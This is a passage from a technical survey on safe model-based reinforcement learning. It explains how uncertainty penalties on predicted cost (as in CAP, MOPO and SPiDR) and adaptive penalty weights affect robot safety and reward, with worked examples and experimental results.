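Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's penalty may leave the agent with no acceptable policy. In practice, CAP therefore adds $\kappa\,u(s,a)$ to the cost of each step, where $u$ is one of the uncertainty measures from the previous section. The penalty weight $\kappa$ replaces $\gamma\beta$ and also has to make up for any mismatch between $u$ and the real error. The theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over, because nobody has shown that $\kappa u$ is at least as large as the error it is meant to cover.

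When the cost can only be 0 or 1, CAP adds the uncertainty earlier, to the logit that its cost network outputs. The logit is above zero when the predicted probability of a cost is above 50%. CAP predicts a cost of 1 if the sum of the logit and the uncertainty is positive. For example, a skid with a predicted probability of 27% has a logit of −1, so CAP predicts a cost of 1 once the uncertainty term exceeds 1.

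In environments with continuous states, CAP chooses its actions with the constrained cross-entropy method, which searches for a good sequence of actions:

1. Draw many action sequences from a Gaussian distribution (500 for CAP's low-dimensional tasks, each 30 steps long).
2. Predict the reward and the inflated cost of each sequence with the world model.
3. If at least 50 sequences are within the cost limit, keep the 50 with the highest reward. If fewer than 50 are, keep the 50 with the lowest inflated cost, whatever their reward.
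4. Fit a new Gaussian to the 50 and repeat. After five rounds, its mean is the plan.

For images, CAP draws 1,000 sequences of 12 steps, keeps 100 and runs ten rounds.

A small invented example shows how $\kappa$ changes the choice. The planner has four sequences, keeps two, and has a limit of 15.

| Sequence | Reward | Predicted cost | Total uncertainty | Inflated cost, $\kappa=1$ | Inflated cost, $\kappa=3$ |
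|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 37 |
| B | 70 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| D | 40 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Without a penalty, the planner keeps A and B. With $\kappa=1$, it drops A, which has an acceptable predicted cost but relies on poorly known parts of the environment, and keeps B and C. With $\kappa=3$, only D is within the limit, so the planner falls back to keeping the two with the lowest costs, D and C. Reward no longer affects the choice, and a planner that stays in this mode won't learn the task.

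The planner also ignores any cost beyond its last predicted step. With a horizon of 30 steps, an action that makes a crash unavoidable 40 steps later looks safe.

### Collision avoidance and offline learning

The idea of raising a predicted risk where the model is uncertain is older than CAP. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used it on a drone and a radio-controlled car that had to learn about obstacles by hitting them. An ensemble of networks received a camera image and a planned sequence of actions and predicted the probability of a collision. The planner used a more cautious probability,

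$$\tilde P=L\big(\text{mean}+\kappa\times\text{standard deviation}\big),$$

where $L$ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. (Kahn and colleagues write $\lambda$ for this weight, as do the two later papers below. Here $\lambda$ remains the Lagrange multiplier.) With a mean logit of −3, a standard deviation of 2 and $\kappa=2$, the estimated probability rises from 5% to 73%. They add the uncertainty before applying $L$ because $L$ is nearly flat at the extremes. Networks that disagree widely about how negative the logit is can still all output probabilities near zero.

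The planner multiplied $\tilde P$ by a collision cost proportional to the square of the speed and added the result to the cost of doing the task badly, without setting a budget for collision cost. The robot therefore moved slowly in unfamiliar surroundings, so its first collisions were gentle, and it sped up as the networks' predictions converged.

In simulation, a larger $\kappa$ reduced high-speed crashes but slowed learning. To test whether uncertainty mattered or any extra caution would have worked as well, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the drone worse at its task, while a constant of 100 made it safer but far too slow. The benefit therefore came from being more cautious where the model was more uncertain.

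The tests on real machines were small. The drone had fewer collisions with $\kappa=2$ than without a penalty, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. With the penalty, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove about as well as without it. However, Kahn and colleagues ran each setting only twice. They warn that a robot will be "perpetually scared" if its uncertainty estimates are too high.

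CAP takes much of its mathematics from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, who studied offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot collect more. An offline agent can never correct its model through experience, so a policy that exploits the model's errors remains wrong until someone deploys it. MOPO subtracts the uncertainty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\kappa\,u(s,a).$$

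The same sum of one-step errors shows that, if $\kappa u$ is large enough, the penalised return is never higher than the true return. Yu and colleagues also limit what this caution can cost. For the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-2\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the return of $\pi$, and the penalty then lowers that estimate further. Ma and colleagues do not prove a similar guarantee for CAP. A penalty inside a constraint can exclude every good policy, while a penalty on reward only lowers each policy's score. However, a high enough predicted return can outweigh MOPO's penalty, whereas CAP counts the uncertainty towards the budget.

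Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the same kind of model-based learner without the penalty. MOPO had the higher average score on 11 of 12 standard data sets, although the scores varied a lot between training runs. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle after learning from data on running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO scored 14. The best episode in the data scored 2,312 on the new task, so the agent could outperform its training data even with the penalty.

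In practice, MOPO measures uncertainty by the largest predicted standard deviation, which CAP later adopted for low-dimensional states. Yu and colleagues say this measure has no theoretical guarantee. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Yu and colleagues tried no other measure, and ensemble-based alternatives came later. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) instead penalises reward for epistemic uncertainty, and applies the method to real robots.

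### SPiDR: from simulator to real robot

Many robots learn in a physics simulator written by engineers, where the model error is the gap between the simulator and reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) adds a cost penalty for this gap, so that a policy trained only in simulation stays within its cost budget on the real robot.

The usual way to prepare for the gap is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many versions of the simulator that vary properties such as mass and motor strength. The policy has to satisfy the constraint on average across these versions, but the average cost can be lower than the real cost. In one of As and colleagues' theoretical examples, the rewarding action leads to a costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator but 0.7 in reality. The budget permits 0.6, so the policy satisfies the constraint during training but violates it when deployed.

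SPiDR's bound has the same form as CAP's but uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. This suits continuous states better. If a simulator without noise places the robot 1 cm from where it really ends up, the total variation distance is already at its maximum of 1, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 cm. The bound replaces $\beta$ with a Lipschitz constant, the most that future cost can change per unit of distance between states. Yu and colleagues considered this option for MOPO but chose total variation because nobody can verify that such a constant exists in their setting. The constant may also be very large at the edge of an obstacle, where moving the robot by a centimetre can turn a safe path into a crash.

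SPiDR estimates the gap from disagreement between simulators. At each step it applies the same action in several versions of the simulator, computes the variance of each component of the next state, and adds the variances to get $v(s,a)$. The agent then trains on $c+\kappa v$ with any standard method for constrained problems. Because $v$ depends on the range of physical parameters the engineers chose, it does not shrink as the agent collects more simulated data, unlike disagreement between learned networks.

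As and colleagues prove that a policy is safe on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the true gap. To connect $v$ to the gap, they need further assumptions, mainly that reality behaves much like the average over the simulators and that the predicted next states always have some spread. If every version of the simulator left out the same physical effect, $v$ could be small where the gap was large.

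In one such case, As and colleagues trained policies on a simple model of a race car and then tested them on a simulated car with realistic tyre forces and motor behaviour. Of the four methods compared, only SPiDR kept within the budget. It also met the constraint on the other five simulated tasks, whereas plain domain randomisation failed on all six. Eight simulator versions per step were enough to maintain safety on the three tasks where they varied the number.

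They then ran policies on a real remote-controlled race car (five trials each) and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot (ten trials each). The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range. On both machines, domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target. On the Go1, it walked about as well as domain randomisation did. Another safe method, RAMU, completed only 12% of its Go1 trials without falling, but it was trained without domain randomisation, so that comparison is weak evidence about the penalty.

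Simpler forms of caution did not make the car safe. A policy trained with a wider range of simulated throttle strengths still violated the constraint on the realistic simulated car. On the real car, reducing the simulated budget to 7.5 or 0 lowered the cost, but not enough. A smaller budget acts like a penalty that is the same everywhere, much like the constant in Kahn and colleagues' experiment. However, the training algorithm also struggled to satisfy a budget of zero.

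As et al. describe SPiDR as safe on its first use in the real world, but they used real trials to choose the penalty weight $\kappa$. They measured $v$ in simulation and picked a range of weights that made the penalty about as large as the cost. On the real robot, they then started with the largest weight and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the budget. The first trial is therefore safe only if the designer's initial weight is large enough, and the good task performance depends partly on costs measured on the real robot.

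## Excessive caution and penalties that adjust themselves

An agent that overestimates cost gives up reward it could have earned safely. That is why As and colleagues lowered SPiDR's penalty weight after measuring the cost on a real robot. CAP adjusts its own weight up or down after every episode, but it raises a weight that is too low only after the agent has exceeded the budget.

### Penalties that use up the budget

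A small penalty becomes large over a long episode because the agent adds it at every step. On the Safety Gym tasks, a penalty that averages 0.025 per step uses up the whole budget of 25, even for a policy that never does anything unsafe. Discounting helps only a little, since with $\gamma=0.99$ a constant penalty still sums to 100 times its per-step value.

The sum also treats all the errors as if they went in the same direction. Suppose a model's cost prediction is off by about 1 at each of 20 steps. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error is typically about 4.5 (the square root of 20). A penalty that covers each step separately adds 20. That is appropriate when a single mistake, such as a wrong estimate of the floor's grip, shifts every prediction in the same direction, but the agent usually can't tell whether its errors are independent or share a cause.

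If the penalties push every policy over the budget, the constrained problem has no solution. In their gridworld experiments, Ma and colleagues address this before training by starting with a penalty weight of $\kappa=10$ and halving it until at least one policy fits the budget. The weight used at the start of training therefore depends on how strict the budget is as well as on how uncertain the model is, so a designer who sets a stricter budget may end up with a weaker penalty.

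In the continuous tasks, CAP's planner instead falls back on the plans with the lowest inflated cost. That fallback probably explains why HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, hardly moved when $\kappa$ was fixed at 10. Its cost is its speed, and it finished training with a cost of 5.4 on a budget of 152. Its return was −36.5, worse than the −29.3 from random actions.

### A safe route that the agent never tries

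Too much caution can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would make it less cautious. Suppose a route takes 20 steps and has a true cost of 2, which the model predicts correctly. The agent has a cost budget of 10 and adds a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ to the predicted cost of each step, where $n$ is the number of times it has taken the route.

| Visits | Penalty per step | Estimated cost | Within the budget of 10? |
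|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | No |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12 | No |
| 7 | 0.38 | 9.6 | Yes |
| 16 | 0.25 | 7 | Yes |

Seven visits would be enough to clear the route. But after one visit the estimate is 22, so the agent takes other routes, and even after a million steps on them, $n$ is still 1 and the estimate is still 22.

Real agents can sometimes escape this trap. Routes can share steps, and a neural network can generalise, so an ensemble that has seen many similar corridors may already agree about a new one. But *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, a 2025 paper on safe exploration, points out that the truly safe policies can form separate groups. An agent that starts in one group and only runs safe policies cannot discover the others. Wendl and colleagues note that pessimism may exclude the best policy at first. Their agent earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states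 so that the set of acceptable policies grows.

A smaller penalty weight would also allow the route. With a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt n$ per step, the estimate after one visit is $2+20\kappa$, which is within the budget if $\kappa$ is at most 0.4.

### CAP's update rule

CAP changes $\kappa$ by comparing the budget $d$ with the cost that the agent really incurred:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(\text{measured cost}-d)\big),$$

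where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. If the agent stays below its budget, $\kappa$ falls, and if it exceeds the budget, $\kappa$ rises. In the example, suppose the agent keeps to a familiar route with a cost of 4, and $\alpha=0.01$. Each episode lowers $\kappa$ by 0.06, so it drops from 1 to 0.4 in ten episodes, and the agent then tries the new route.

Ma and colleagues call this proportional-integral control, a standard engineering method that responds to both the current error and the sum of past errors. However, the rule they print uses only the sum: apart from the limit at zero, $\kappa$ is its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the total of all excesses so far. The basic update for the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ has the same form, so $\kappa$ can overshoot in the same way.

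The measured cost is noisy because, in the continuous tasks, it comes from a single episode. Suppose the robot keeps using the narrow passage (collision cost 50, budget 15) and the true collision probability is 0.4, which violates the constraint. With $\alpha=0.01$, each collision-free episode lowers $\kappa$ by 0.15, and each episode with a collision raises it by 0.35. On average $\kappa$ rises by 0.05 per episode, as it should. But about one time in five, the first three episodes are collision-free and $\kappa$ drops by 0.45, even though the route is unsafe. Averaging over more episodes would reduce the noise, but $\kappa$ would then respond more slowly.

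The rule already responds late. A robot that hasn't yet learned to run stays below a speed limit, so $\kappa$ falls even if the robot's model is poor. According to the list of settings, CAP uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, to update $\kappa$ in its continuous tasks. While the excess keeps the same sign, $\kappa$ moves by roughly the learning rate per episode, whatever the size of the excess. On HalfCheetah the learning rate is 0.1 and $\kappa$ starts at 1, so ten slow episodes could bring it close to zero just before the robot becomes fast enough to exceed its budget.

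When the budget is zero, $\kappa$ can never fall, because it falls only when the measured cost is below the budget, and costs are never negative. Ma and colleagues tested CAP with a zero budget in Car-Racing, their image-based task, where the car incurs a cost of 1 whenever a wheel skids. Every skid raises $\kappa$ permanently, and if the initial value is too high, the rule can't lower it. The total penalty can still shrink, since the uncertainty that $\kappa$ multiplies may fall with more data.

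### How κ differs from λ

The same formula updates $\kappa$ and $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ sets how much weight the agent gives to the predicted cost, while $\kappa$ changes the prediction itself.

If the model predicts no cost on a route it has little data on, multiplying that prediction by $\lambda$ gives zero, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Raising $\kappa$ can still steer the agent away, because the uncertainty on that route is high. The agent may also exceed its budget in a part of the building that the model has learned well, because its planner looks only 30 steps ahead and misses a later crash. The uncertainty there is low, so raising $\kappa$ barely changes the plan there but makes the agent more cautious everywhere else.

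The two also respond differently to a model that underestimates cost. If $\lambda$ relies on the model's estimate, it falls when it should rise, whereas CAP's $\kappa$ relies on real episodes and rises. (CAP has no $\lambda$ of its own. Its planner applies the cost limit directly.)

With a budget of zero, $\lambda$ cannot fall either. This may partly explain a result on Car-Racing, where Ma and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method that adjusts only $\lambda$. It learned to leave the car standing still, which avoids skids but earns a return of −3.2.

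### Fixed and adjustable weights compared

Ma and colleagues first compared the adjustable $\kappa$ with fixed values on the 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, with 30 iterations per run. The table gives averages over the 100 runs.

| $\kappa$ | Reward | Cost (budget 0.1) | Policies that violated the constraint, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
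| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

The adjustable weight achieved higher reward and fewer violations than every fixed weight above zero. From the second iteration on, the fixed weights kept the average cost below the budget, but violations continued to accumulate. The same $\kappa$ was too small for some grids and too large for others, so the average cost didn't reveal the violations. This is good evidence for choosing $\kappa$ separately for each environment.

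It is much weaker evidence for the theorem, whose penalty is far larger. With the same $\delta$ and $\beta$ as before, the theorem's penalty is $\kappa/\sqrt n$ with $\kappa$ at about 880. CAP's search starts at 10 and only goes down from there, and $\kappa$ mostly drifted downwards during training. The guarantee only needs the penalty to be at least as large as the model's error. CAP's penalty may still have been that large, but a count of violations doesn't show whether it was. A direct test would compare the penalty with the error in every cell, which is possible in a gridworld because the experimenter knows the true probabilities.

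The count of zero violations needs two qualifications. First, it presumably leaves out some policies from the first iteration. CAP earned more on average in that iteration than the best safe policy, so some of its policies must have exceeded the budget, and Ma and colleagues explain that the initial policy may break the constraint. Second, the gridworld agent seems to have updated $\kappa$ with the exact expected cost, which a real robot would not know. Single-episode estimates are used only for the larger tasks.

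The larger tests ran for about 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing. Returns and costs are averages over the last ten episodes.

| $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah: return | Cost (budget 152) | Violating episodes | Car-Racing: return | Cost (budget 0) | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
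| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |

On HalfCheetah, with a fixed penalty weight of 1, the robot stayed within the budget in every episode, but it left about a quarter of the budget unused and got 25% less reward than with the adjustable weight. With a fixed weight of 0.1, it ran faster than the budget allows in most episodes. With the adjustable weight, it came close to the limit and exceeded it in fewer than two episodes, so the delay in updating the weight did little harm on this task.

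The Car-Racing results are less clearly a success for safety. The car skidded in three times as many episodes with the adjustable weight as with a fixed weight of 1, though it also earned more than three times the return. All weights from 1 upwards reached the same final cost. The adjustable weight started at 0.1 and could only rise, so the car learned to drive while the penalty was small and became more careful later.

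These tests also didn't include any fixed weights between 0.1 and 1. A fixed weight such as 0.7 might have matched the adjustable one on HalfCheetah. The results show that the rule can find a workable strength without a manual search, but they don't show that changing $\kappa$ during training is better than a well-chosen constant.

### Learning from real violations

The main objection to the rule is that it raises $\kappa$ only after the agent has exceeded its budget, so it cannot prevent the violation that triggers the increase. The theorem's guarantee also no longer holds under this rule.

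Ma and colleagues give up the guarantee so that the agent can learn. They argue that no fixed penalty weight suits every environment, task and stage of training. Too high a weight discourages exploration and makes training unstable. The agent has to run its policy in the real environment anyway, so the cost measured there indicates whether the penalty is too strong without extra data collection.

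But $\kappa$ matters most on the routes the agent avoids, and the agent doesn't measure its cost there. In the 20-step example, $\kappa$ fell to 0.4 because a familiar route had a low cost, which is not evidence that the model is accurate elsewhere. If the new route's true cost had been 20 instead of 2, and the model had still predicted 2, the agent would have tried the route at the same moment. It would then have incurred a cost of 20, and $\kappa$ would have risen by only 0.1. The model would also learn from the mistake, but only after the violation.

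The rule also doesn't maintain a safety margin below the limit. While the measured cost is below the budget, $\kappa$ keeps falling until it reaches zero. Otherwise, it settles only where the average cost equals the budget, and if the cost varies from episode to episode, many episodes will then exceed it. A designer who wants a margin has to set the budget below the true limit. The rule may be acceptable for a speed limit that protects a robot's joints from wear, but it is poorly suited to preventing harm that must not happen even once.

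### Reward lost as pessimism increases

Overly strict agents also earned less reward in more recent experiments. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) tested a planner in simulated navigation tasks with fixed limits on predicted long-term cost, ranging from 1 to 25. With the lowest limits, the agent learned almost nothing. Its early policies were unsafe, so the predicted cost was far above the limit, and reward started to rise only once the prediction fell below it. Higher limits let the agent learn, but violations rose steeply. This resembles the trap of the unvisited route, although the planner had no separate uncertainty penalty.

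Predicting cost only three steps ahead avoided the slow start but required a very small cost limit. Latyshev and colleagues note that a limit of 1 per three-step plan would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

They also compared training the policy on the highest of an ensemble's cost estimates with training it on the average. Using the highest generally reduced violations, but on two of the tasks it lowered reward without making the agent safer. Tightening the budget was no better. When they reduced PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 2 on a box-pushing task, its return fell from 4.4 to 1.5 and its cost rose from 24 to 34. Costs vary a lot between runs, so the increase may be chance, but the stricter budget clearly did not make the agent safer on that task.

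Wendl and colleagues report a milder tradeoff for their method, SOOPER. They varied the penalty weight on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. Higher weights made the agent satisfy the constraint more consistently, and lower weights gave somewhat more reward, but no setting caused a large loss. This is probably because SOOPER switches to a cautious policy that already works when the pessimistic estimate is too high, so the agent still makes progress and collects data. In another test, they started from three such policies with different degrees of caution, and the agent reached near-optimal reward from all of them.

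*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned world model, varies the initial weight on safety cost rather than the penalty on uncertainty. In one simulated task, raising this weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increased task success from 46% to 74% and safe success from 38% to 58%. At 0.6, they fell to 36% and 26%, so too much weight on safety also made the robot complete the task safely less often.

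### When a larger penalty doesn't reduce harm

CAP's rule assumes that raising $\kappa$ lowers the real cost. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) describes a task where this may be false. A simulated robot with a laser distance sensor had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It collided in 26% of episodes without an uncertainty penalty, 30% with a penalty weight of 1, and 34% with a weight of 5.

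Wang explains that the model was most uncertain in open areas with little data. Moving obstacles were fairly predictable once the sensor had picked them up, so uncertainty was low near them. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps. Across all the states the robot visited, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11.

The increase in collisions from 26% to 34% may be chance, because each rate comes from 200 episodes and could be off by about six points either way. It is unlikely, though, that the uncertainty penalty made the robot much safer. The planner's objective included the distance to the goal, a small penalty for effort and the uncertainty, but no predicted collision cost. The experiment therefore tests uncertainty as a replacement for a cost estimate, while CAP adds uncertainty to one. When Wang replaced the uncertainty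 with a network trained on past collisions, the collision rate fell to 14%. Nobody has tested the network and the uncertainty penalty together on this task.

Wang limits the claim to environments that the agent can only partly observe and where a small change in position can turn a safe step into a crash. Many mobile robots work in such environments. If a larger penalty did cause more collisions there, CAP's rule would raise $\kappa$ further after each collision, which would cause still more collisions.

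### Newer ways to set the strength

Wang suggests first checking on recorded episodes whether the uncertainty measure is higher where harm occurred. If it is, the designer should use the smallest penalty weight that meets the safety target, since a larger one keeps the robot from its goal without making it safer. The check needs examples of harm, so it suits a simulator better than a new machine.

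Latyshev and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a comparison to a policy trained to be safe. Their agent, SPOWL, also has a planner that looks for better plans. The planner predicts the average reward and cost of following the policy, then accepts only plans with at least as much reward and no more cost. If it finds none, it uses the policy's own actions, so there is always a solution. The limit becomes stricter as the policy becomes safer. Early in training, however, an unsafe policy sets a loose limit, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur then.

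*SHAPO* (2026) instead changes the degree of pessimism on a schedule. One version starts with low pessimism, so as not to suppress exploration, and raises it as the agent gains experience. A second version aims for a fixed percentile throughout, but its correction can shrink to nothing too soon because it depends on a data count that grows faster than the information in the data. Both versions gave a better tradeoff between safety and efficiency than a PID Lagrangian method. The rising schedule is the reverse of a $1/\sqrt n$ penalty, which is strongest when the agent has the least data. It makes early learning easier by accepting more risk when the agent knows least about its environment.

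## Caution in the dynamics, the cost model or the cost value

CAP adds its penalty to the predicted cost of each step. An agent can also apply caution earlier in the calculation, by assuming the worst dynamics consistent with its models, or later, by raising its estimate of total future cost. These choices can lead to different decisions about the same route, even with the same models and data.

### One route, three estimates

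Suppose three models fit a robot's data equally well. Each predicts exactly one collision, with a cost of 1, on a three-step route, but the predicted timing differs.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction at each step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation at each step | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.4 |

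If the robot picks the worst model for the whole episode, its estimate is 1, and it accepts the route under a budget of 2. If it takes the highest prediction or adds a standard deviation at each step, it rejects the route.

The estimates differ because the robot can look for the worst case before or after it adds up the steps. If $c_{i,t}$ is the cost that model $i$ predicts at step $t$, then

$$\max_i\sum_t c_{i,t}\;\le\;\sum_t\max_i c_{i,t}.$$

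Standard deviations behave the same way, since the standard deviation of the total is never larger than the sum of the steps' standard deviations. The two sides are equal when the same model is the worst at every step.

If one of the three models is correct, the true cost is 1, and the higher estimates reject a route that is within the budget. But an ensemble is only a sample of the models that fit the data. A fourth model that predicts all three collisions might fit just as well, especially if the three places have little in common. The estimate of 1 is safe only if some model in the ensemble predicts at least the true cost over the whole route. The estimate of 3 requires only that, at each step, at least one model predicts at least the true cost of that step.

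The table below gives a typical formula for each placement. $\hat J_c^{\,i}(\pi)$ is the total cost that model $i$ predicts, and $\bar c_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' costs at step $t$. $\bar Q_c$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates from several cost critics, which are networks that estimate total future cost.

| Placement | Cautious estimate | Computation | Typical failure |
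|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, one model per episode | $\max_i \hat J_c^{\,i}(\pi)$ | A full prediction with every model | Reality combines the errors of several models |
| Cost of each step | $\sum_t(\bar c_t+\kappa\,\sigma_t)$ | One extra term per step | The sum includes harms that cannot all happen |
| Cost critic | $\bar Q_c+\kappa\,\sigma_Q$ | Several critics to train, but no predicted episodes when the agent acts | All the critics make the same mistake |

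A critic trained on one of the three models would learn a total of 1. Three such critics would agree, so the critic placement would also accept the route.

### Switching models during an episode

Many agents draw a new model at random for every predicted step, as in the TS1 variant of PETS. In the example, each step then has a one-in-three chance of a collision, independently of the others. The average is still one collision per episode, but 30% of the predicted episodes have none and 26% have two or three, although each model on its own predicts exactly one.

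If model A instead predicts a collision at all three steps while B and C predict none, the totals are 3, 0 and 0, which is a much more dangerous kind of disagreement. Resampling produces the same distribution as before, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The correct standard deviation is 0 in the original example and 1.41 in this one.

Resampling can also change the predicted probability of a crash. Suppose one network out of five predicts a crash at every step of a ten-step plan. If each predicted episode uses one network throughout, 20% of the episodes crash. If each step draws a network at random, 89% do, because one step with the pessimistic network is enough. But if the robot crashes only after drifting in the same direction for ten steps, and only one network predicts that drift, resampling reduces the predicted probability from 20% to about one in ten million.

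### An opponent that chooses the dynamics

An agent can search for the worst dynamics instead of choosing from a handful of networks. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for reward. Their model predicts a mean next state $\mu(s,a)$ and an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$. An imaginary opponent then picks any next state within the error bounds:

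$$\tilde f(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+b\,\eta(s,a)\,\sigma(s,a),\qquad -1\le\eta(s,a)\le 1 .$$

The number $b$ sets the width of the bounds. The opponent chooses $\eta$ separately for each component of the state to minimise the total reward. Curi and colleagues do not use a cost budget, but the same construction would give a cautious cost estimate if the opponent maximised total cost.

Because $\eta$ depends on the state, the opponent can vary it during an episode. In a corridor with a hazard on the left near the entrance and another on the right near the exit, a constant but unknown sideways drift can push the robot into only one of them. The opponent can use a leftward drift at the entrance and a rightward one at the exit, so the robot hits both. Taking the highest prediction at each step has the same effect.

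Another opponent in the method applies real disturbances, such as an icy road. When the disturbance is a fixed property, such as the robot's mass, Curi and colleagues make this opponent choose one value without using the state, which gives a worst case for the whole episode.

If the model is calibrated, the true dynamics lie within the opponent's bounds, and the worst-case return is never higher than the true one. Neural networks aren't automatically calibrated, so Curi and colleagues suggest recalibrating the networks' one-step predictions. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the opponent's choices come from a separate neural network that the agent has to train much like a policy. If this training doesn't find the worst case, the estimate is not pessimistic enough.

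In return, uncertainty raises the worst-case cost only where it could lead to harm. If a robot's exact stopping position in an empty hall is uncertain, its worst-case cost is zero because no position within the bounds is dangerous. CAP's penalty would still add to the predicted cost there.

To test whether the pessimism mattered, Curi and colleagues trained a version that chose the worst disturbances for average dynamics instead of pessimistic dynamics. They then froze each learned policy and trained a new opponent against it for 200 episodes. The full method had better worst-case returns, and on a pendulum-balancing task it was the only method that found a robust policy. The difference was smaller when the agent and the opponent acted through the same motors. These tests measured reward under disturbances, so they don't show how the method would affect violations of a cost budget.

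### The robust cross-entropy method

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, use an ensemble inside a planner. Each of $B$ dynamics networks predicts its own path for the same sequence of actions. The planner averages the rewards but takes the highest cost at every step:

$$\hat C=\sum_t \rho^{\,t}\,\max_{b=1,\dots,B}\, c\big(s^{b}_{t+1}\big).$$

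Here $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that network $b$ predicts, and $\rho$ discounts later costs. Without discounting, the estimate for the three-step route would be 3. Liu and colleagues set $\rho=0.4$, which reduces it to 1.56. With this setting, a collision at the eighth and last step of a plan would add less than 0.002 to the estimate.

The discount matters less than these figures suggest, because Liu and colleagues require a predicted cost of zero. Whatever the discount, a plan is acceptable only if no network predicts a collision at any step. With a budget of zero, the planner also accepts the same plans whether it uses the worst network at each step or over the whole episode. The choice between these two rules matters when the budget is above zero, or when every plan looks unsafe and the planner has to rank them.

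The planner draws 500 action sequences and keeps the 12 acceptable ones with the highest reward, or all the acceptable ones if there are fewer than 12. It selects by lowest predicted cost only when none is acceptable, whereas CAP does so whenever there are too few acceptable sequences to fill its quota.

On a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot has to reach a goal, the robust method took an average of 16 unsafe steps in its first 10,000 training steps, while a planner that subtracted a large penalty from the reward took 184. With a car-like robot, the averages were 7 and 104. Each average is over three runs. Both planners used the same networks and the same method of sampling paths, and Liu and colleagues say that only the optimisation differed. The comparison therefore shows the value of discarding unsafe plans instead of penalising them. It does not test the effect of using the worst-case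 cost. That would require a version of the same planner that averages costs across the networks.

### What an ensemble of cost predictors misses

The planner from Liu's group is cautious about where the robot will go, but it relies on one classifier to decide whether a predicted state is unsafe. If all the dynamics networks predict that the robot will drive over a wet patch, and the classifier's training data included no wet patches, the planner adds no caution. An ensemble of cost predictors addresses this problem. Each predictor learns the cost of a state from the recorded data, and the agent uses their highest prediction, or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

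But an ensemble of cost predictors misses the uncertainty when only the dynamics are unknown. Suppose three dynamics networks predict that the robot will stop 10 cm outside a hazard, 4 cm outside it and 2 cm inside it. If the agent averages these positions, it places the robot 4 cm outside. Five cost predictors that have learned the hazard's exact boundary will all predict a cost of 0 there. The agent detects the danger only if it computes the cost at each predicted position, which gives 0, 0 and 1.

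To account for uncertainty about both the dynamics and the cost, the agent can evaluate every cost predictor on the path predicted by each dynamics network. With five of each, the agent computes 25 cost estimates per step but predicts only five paths.

### Why optimisation favours underestimated costs

With a cost critic, the agent doesn't have to predict a whole episode every time it needs a cost estimate. The critic learns from a target that combines the current step's cost with the critic's own estimate for the next state. Learning from its own estimate introduces an error that is separate from any error in the dynamics.

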